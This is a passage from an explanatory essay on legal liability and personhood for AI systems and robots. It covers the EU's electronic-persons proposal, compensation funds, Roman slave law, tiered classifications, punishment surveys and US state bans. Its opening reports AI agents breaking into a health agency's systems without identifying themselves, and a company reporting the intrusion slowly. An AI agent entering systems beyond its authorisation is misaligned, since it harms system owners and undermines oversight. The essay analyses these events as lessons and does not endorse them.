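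Website owners need to know whose agent they are dealing with. Some of OpenAI's agents reached the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's data through other companies' browsing services, so the site's records may not have shown that the agents were OpenAI's. An agent could carry its deployer's name in a verifiable form, much as the British principles suggested for robots, and a site could check it before answering requests. Criminals wouldn't identify their agents this way, but a site could treat unnamed agents with more suspicion, and a company whose agent overreached by accident would be easier to contact.

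A company should notify the owner of a system as soon as it has good reason to think its agent has entered that system, even if it doesn't yet know what the agent took. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned this lesson. The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI used a mailbox where security researchers report flaws in the agency's websites, which was a poor place to report an intrusion by its own agent.

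OpenAI and Anthropic had been left to decide whether to report breaches by their agents, and both told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to do so. Parliament's AI committee wants to stop regulators from using the information in a company's report to penalize it, while leaving them free to investigate independently. This would spare some companies a penalty they deserve, but victims may never learn of an intrusion unless the company tells them. The protection is therefore probably worth having if it is limited to prompt and complete reports, which would exclude a company that withheld the facts for a month.

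## Electronic persons: the proposal to stop treating robots as things

Uber, Tesla, Air Canada and OpenAI are all companies, so a court could order any of them to pay for what their machines did. In 2017 the European Parliament worried that people harmed by future robots might have nobody to sue. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would themselves pay for any damage they caused.

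Such a robot would be a legal person, meaning something that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons too, so the proposal didn't depend on robots being conscious.

### What Parliament asked for in 2017

The proposal takes up only a few lines of *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a long resolution that the European Parliament passed on 16 February 2017. The resolution's preamble rejects part of the tool argument, stating that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can be considered "simple tools in ...".

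Members were thinking of robots that learn from their own experience. Ordinary liability rules let a victim claim from a person who could have foreseen and avoided the harm, but when one of these robots causes harm, there might be no such person. This is Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap, except that Parliament cared less about blame than about who would pay. It thought the product liability rules of the time wouldn't fill the gap, because the injured person had to prove a defect. It also worried about contracts. If a machine picks a supplier, negotiates a price and closes the deal by itself, it may be unclear under the old rules who agreed to what.

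Parliament asked the Commission to study several remedies:

- Makers or owners could have to insure their robots, as car owners do.
- A fund could compensate victims when no insurance applied.
- Makers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund, or jointly took out insurance, could have their own liability limited.
- A public register could link each robot to its fund, and show who had contributed and how much the fund would pay for damage to property.
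- "In the long run", the most sophisticated robots could become electronic persons.

The resolution wasn't law, and it stated that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". It also said that injured people should not receive less compensation merely because a machine had hurt them. That is hard to reconcile with making robots electronic persons, because a robot that is solely liable can pay only until its money runs out.

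### The experts' letter and the retreat

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, who teaches law at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter urging the Commission to reject the idea. More than 150 experts had signed it by April, according to Cuddy's *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (2018), and 257 by June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). The signatories called electronic personhood "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

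The signatories thought science fiction had led Parliament to overestimate robots. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. If the law treated robots like human beings, robots would gain human rights such as the right to dignity. If it treated them like companies, each robot would need people behind it to direct it. They also warned that personhood would let manufacturers avoid responsibility, as MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) reported.

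The argument about human rights is weak. A company can own a factory but can't vote or marry, so a legislature could likewise give robots a duty to pay for damage and very little else. The warning about manufacturers is much stronger, because it applies even to a robot with no rights beyond owning the money in its fund.

One signatory, writing on the RENFORCE Blog, also found the definition of autonomy unworkable. Parliament had defined it as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence", but somebody has to build every robot, and that is an external influence. And if following rules counts as taking decisions, then the Game of Life, a simple program that switches squares on a grid on and off, takes decisions too. This is a practical problem because victims, owners and insurers need to know before an accident which robots are persons.

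The Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies rejected the idea the following year in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). It wrote that even harm caused by fully autonomous machines generally comes from risks that the law can attribute to existing persons. Where the law can't do this, the group preferred imposing new duties on people over creating a new kind of legal person.

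The European Parliament gave up the idea in October 2020. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) states that AI systems don't need legal personality, because the harm they do is nearly always the result of "someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". Members now wanted the operators of high-risk systems to pay for harm even if nobody proved they had been careless. The Commission didn't propose that law either, and the EU extended its product rules to software instead.

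### A fund to pay victims, or a shield for owners

The case for electronic persons is mostly practical. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot may not know whether the owner, the software company or the sensor maker was careless. If the robot were a legal person, she could sue it and collect from its fund, and the companies could argue later about who should refill the fund. The companies would also know in advance the most they could lose, which might encourage them to invest. Shareholders already have this protection, since they normally lose only what they invested.

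Bryson replied to this case with two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that a legislature can make almost anything a legal person, with any mix of rights and duties. They object that people would use robots to avoid liability, giving them the risky work and leaving victims to sue a machine with no money. This argument doesn't depend on Bryson's view of robots as servants.

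Their main example is the International Tin Council, a legal person that a group of states set up to manage the market for tin. The council ran up large debts, and when the price of tin collapsed in 1985, it couldn't pay its creditors. Britain's highest court held that the creditors couldn't recover the money from the member states. Courts do sometimes look behind a company and make its owners pay, but rarely and unpredictably. A robot might also have nobody behind it still giving it instructions. Once its money was gone, the penalties that remain for a bankrupt human wrongdoer, from an apology to prison, would be useless against it.

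A simple example shows how much depends on the money. A delivery firm registers a large robot as an electronic person and gives it €100,000. The robot drives into a crowd and does €1 million of harm. If *H* is the harm, *F* the robot's fund, *I* its insurance and *W* what a liable owner can pay, the victims are left with a loss of

max(0, *H* − *F* − *I* − *W*)

| Rule | Victims receive | Victims' remaining loss |
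|---|---|---|
| Only the robot is liable | €100,000 | €900,000 |
| The robot must also have €500,000 of insurance | €600,000 | €400,000 |
| The robot must also have €900,000 of insurance | €1,000,000 | €0 |
| The owner is also liable but has only €300,000 | €400,000 | €600,000 |
| The owner is also liable and can pay €900,000 | €1,000,000 | €0 |

Under the first rule, victims get back 10 cents for each euro they lost, however rich the firm is. Owner liability covers the rest only if the owner can pay, which is why car owners in Europe must have liability insurance. Insurance covers the rest only if the policy is large enough.

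The rule also affects how careful the firm will be. Suppose the robot has a 1 percent chance of such an accident each year, and a better sensor costing €4,000 a year would halve it. The sensor prevents an average of €5,000 of harm a year, so it is worth buying. But if only the robot is liable, the firm can lose no more than the €100,000 it put in. The sensor then saves the firm an average of only €500 a year, so the firm will not buy it. If the firm has to pay for all the harm, it will. Insurance has the same effect only if the insurer charges less for robots with the sensor. That may take time, because insurers have few past claims on which to base their prices, as the European Parliament acknowledged in 2020.

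Bryson and her co-authors are therefore right about robots with too little money. A supporter of electronic persons could answer that the law should require robots to have enough money or insurance to cover any likely accident. But then, as the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies pointed out, personhood is a formality, because victims receive what they would have received from an insured owner. Someone other than the robot still has to provide the assets or pay the premiums.

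The remaining advantage is that the victim knows whom to sue, but the law can also ensure this by making a human being or a company liable. The expert group proposed the operator, meaning whoever controls the risk and benefits from the machine. If a factory's heavy transport robot leaves the building and hits a passer-by, the factory should pay even if its staff did nothing wrong. For a self-driving car, the operator might be the owner, who decides on the trips, or the company that keeps updating the software and maps. Under the group's proposal, whichever has more control would pay. Victims could find it hard to judge who that is, so the group wanted legislators to decide in advance for each kind of machine.

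### Roman slaves and their funds

Some lawyers have looked for a model in Roman law, which dealt with slaves who ran businesses for their owners. A slave couldn't own anything, but an owner could let a slave manage a fund, called a *peculium*, which might include money, goods and even other slaves. People who traded with the slave could sue the owner for unpaid debts, normally only up to the value of the fund. If the owner had authorised the deal or put the slave in charge of the business, the owner owed the full amount.

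Different rules applied when a slave damaged property or stole something. The owner could either pay for the wrong or hand the slave over to the victim. An owner who had known about the wrong beforehand and could have prevented it had to pay.

If the delivery robot had run up €1 million in business debts, the *peculium* rule would limit its creditors to €100,000, just as electronic personhood would. But if the firm had put the robot in charge of that business, the creditors could claim the full €1 million. The rule for wrongs would leave the people in the crowd worse off than electronic personhood would, because if the robot were worth €30,000, the firm would hand it over and they would share a damaged robot instead of €100,000.

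The Romans did all this without making the slave a legal person, since the fund remained the owner's property. A modern legislature could likewise require a firm to set money aside for each robot while the firm remained the owner and the defendant. This would give victims the fund that Parliament wanted without creating an electronic person.

The philosopher David Gunkel argues that proposals to treat robots as slaves, including Bryson's, create more problems than they solve. These proposals seem to avoid the choice between person and thing because the law treated slaves partly as both. Roman slaves were property, yet people made agreements with them and courts could punish them for crimes. Giving robots the same status would therefore reproduce the confusion that lawyers are trying to escape, and would also bring in a history of human servitude.

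This is a good reason not to give robots the status of slaves, but the law could adopt the rules about money, such as requiring a fund for a robot, without that status. Employers and shareholders face similar rules today. The comparison also fails on a point that matters for safety, because some slaves saved their *peculium* to buy their freedom and so had a reason to avoid losing it. A robot has no such reason to protect its fund unless its designers have made it care about money.

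### Grading machines between tool and person

Other scholars want the law to have more than two categories. The best-known attempt to place robots on a scale is *Servers and Waiters* (Cofone, 2018). Cofone overstates what Parliament did by writing that it had declared robots to be electronic persons, but the paper's argument doesn't depend on that claim.

Cofone points out that the law already has rules for tools, animals, children, companies and adults, and wants judges to choose the closest comparison for each machine. He considers three features, which he takes from the work of Ryan Calo:

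- **Embodiment** is the ability to act physically on the world.
- **Emergence** is behaviour that is neither fully predictable nor random, because the machine responds to what it meets.
- **Social valence** is the extent to which people treat the machine as they would a human being.

He concludes that emergence and social valence should affect a machine's legal treatment, but embodiment should not. Emergence is clearly relevant, because it affects what an owner could have foreseen. Social valence matters for some questions, such as whether a company has exploited a child's attachment to a robot. But it seems irrelevant to who pays when a robot breaks someone's arm, because the injury is the same however friendly the robot looks.

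Moving a machine along this scale doesn't necessarily make it legally responsible for what it does. If a judge compares it to a dog, its keeper pays for the harm. The choice of comparison can also decide the case, as it would if a customer had sent OpenAI's agent to the Medicare portal. Judges can use the scale to decide what to look at, but they still need a reason to prefer one comparison to another.

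Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, propose fixed classes instead. Assessors would score each machine's computing, physical action, social relationships, and thinking as minimal, moderate or deep. The scores would put the machine in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Typical scores | Examples | Legal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confined actors | Moderate or deep in one or two respects, minimal in social relationships | Factory arms, recommendation algorithms | Stricter product liability and safety certification |
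| Socially aware interactors | At least moderate in three respects, including social relationships | Companion robots, AI tutors | Duties of care for makers and deployers, limited rights for the machine |
| Fully integrated agents | Deep in all four | Future systems that run a city | "Qualified legal personhood" |

A machine could change tier after its sale. Ning and Ding give the example of a cleaning robot that becomes an old person's main companion without any technical change. They would therefore reassess machines after major updates, after a period such as 12 months, or when people report that their relationship with one has changed.

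The middle tier is useful in cases like Moxie's, because requiring the maker to plan for its own closure would have helped the children. But Ning and Ding also want to protect machines in this tier against "arbitrary deactivation". That is a risky way to protect a child or an old person, because it could make people hesitate to switch off a robot that was doing harm. Giving this protection as a right to the user, who could then demand notice or a replacement, would be safer.

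The tiers are also a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare breach would score high for computing and thinking but low for physical action and social relationships. That would make it a confined actor, a class whose effects Ning and Ding describe as bounded, even though it broke into a government website. A software agent with no body could never reach the top tier, however much money it controlled. Each machine in the top tier would still need enough assets or insurance behind it, just as an electronic person would.

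### Surveys on punishing machines

Victims want more than compensation, and some may want to see the machine itself punished. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,559 people about this in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They recruited 3,315 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The other 244 people formed a demographically representative sample and gave similar answers.

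Each participant in the main survey read about a harmful act in medicine or war. The wrongdoer was an AI program, a robot or a human, and was either supervised or completely autonomous. Participants then rated the wrongdoer on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 3 (highest).

| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Human beings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserves punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
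| Aware of what it did | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted machines to receive a lighter punishment than humans, but more than a token one, even though they thought the machines were barely aware of their actions. They rated autonomous machines as more responsible than supervised ones. They also held makers, users and supervisors responsible, rather than blaming only the machines.

The researchers also asked participants what punishing a machine would achieve, on a scale from −2 to 2. Participants doubted that it would give the machine what it deserved (−0.89) or deter it from future offences (−0.75). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay compensation, and giving them physical independence (−0.55). They were more hopeful that a machine could learn from its mistakes (0.55).

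Lima and colleagues suggest that reform may be central to the wish to punish machines, which would mean that people said "punish" but meant "fix". Their own figures count against this. People who expected punishment to reform the machine were no keener on it than anyone else (a correlation of −0.02), while those who expected it to deter the machine were keener (0.34). Many participants also wanted no punishment for machines, so the averages don't show that everyone wants it. And the survey answers had no consequences for participants, so they are weak evidence of what a real victim would demand.

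Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, reviewed the research and found very little on what punishment the public expects. They fear a "satisfaction gap", in which a court punishes a company, or nobody, and victims still feel that no one has dealt with the wrong. In one older experiment they describe, people gave up some of their own reward to reduce the reward of a computer program that had cheated them, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. In another study, participants said that a robot knew it would cause harm and insisted that they meant this literally. That fits badly with the low awareness ratings in Lima's survey, so the wording or the story may greatly affect people's answers.

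None of this is a strong argument for electronic persons. The people who wanted to punish machines mostly refused to give them the assets that would make a fine possible, and perhaps no one would see deleting a program as punishment. It would be more useful to know whether victims feel satisfied when a court punishes the maker instead. In 2021, Lima and colleagues proposed testing this, and Ungless and colleagues were still asking for such research in 2025.

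### American bans and the Law Commission's paper

Several American states, starting with Idaho in 2022, have pre-emptively ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho Representative Tammy Nichols warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). The law that followed denies personhood to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, but does not affect existing companies and other organisations (*Idaho Legislation*, Idaho Pressbooks).

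North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. In March 2026 Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A Tennessee bill that excludes AI from the legal meaning of "human being", "life" and "natural person" was waiting for the governor's signature in late April, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts Tennessee as the fourth state to pass such a measure, out of twelve where legislators have introduced one, but The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending in June.

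Some newer bills go further than Idaho's law. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from personhood and declare them "nonsentient". The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would do the same and also prevent anyone from marrying an AI system. The motives include religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep humans accountable, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* also reports a fear that companies would use AI persons to evade responsibility.

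That fear is reasonable, and a legislature is entitled to decide who can be a legal person. But whether a machine can feel is a question of fact that a vote can't settle. Legislators can keep companies accountable without settling it, because a company could still have to pay for harm done by a machine that felt something. The Regulatory Review objects that these laws permanently close the question of personhood, though a later legislature could repeal them. An official declaration that AI feels nothing might still discourage people from looking for evidence that it does.

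The bans also don't guarantee that victims are compensated, because they prevent a robot from being the defendant without making anyone else pay. A firm could still put each of its robots into a separate company with €100,000 in the bank. That company would be an ordinary legal person, and if its robot did €1 million of harm, the victims could again be €900,000 short. A court might make the parent firm pay, particularly if the firm was careless itself, but compulsory insurance would be more dependable.

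In a July 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law, the Law Commission of England and Wales left open whether AI systems should have legal personality. It described this as a potentially radical option that might fill gaps in liability, but warned that developers could use it to shield themselves. It thought current systems might not be advanced enough to justify the change, but that AI was developing fast enough to make it worth discussing. The paper contained no proposals. In its proposals of October 2026, the commission treated AI systems as products.
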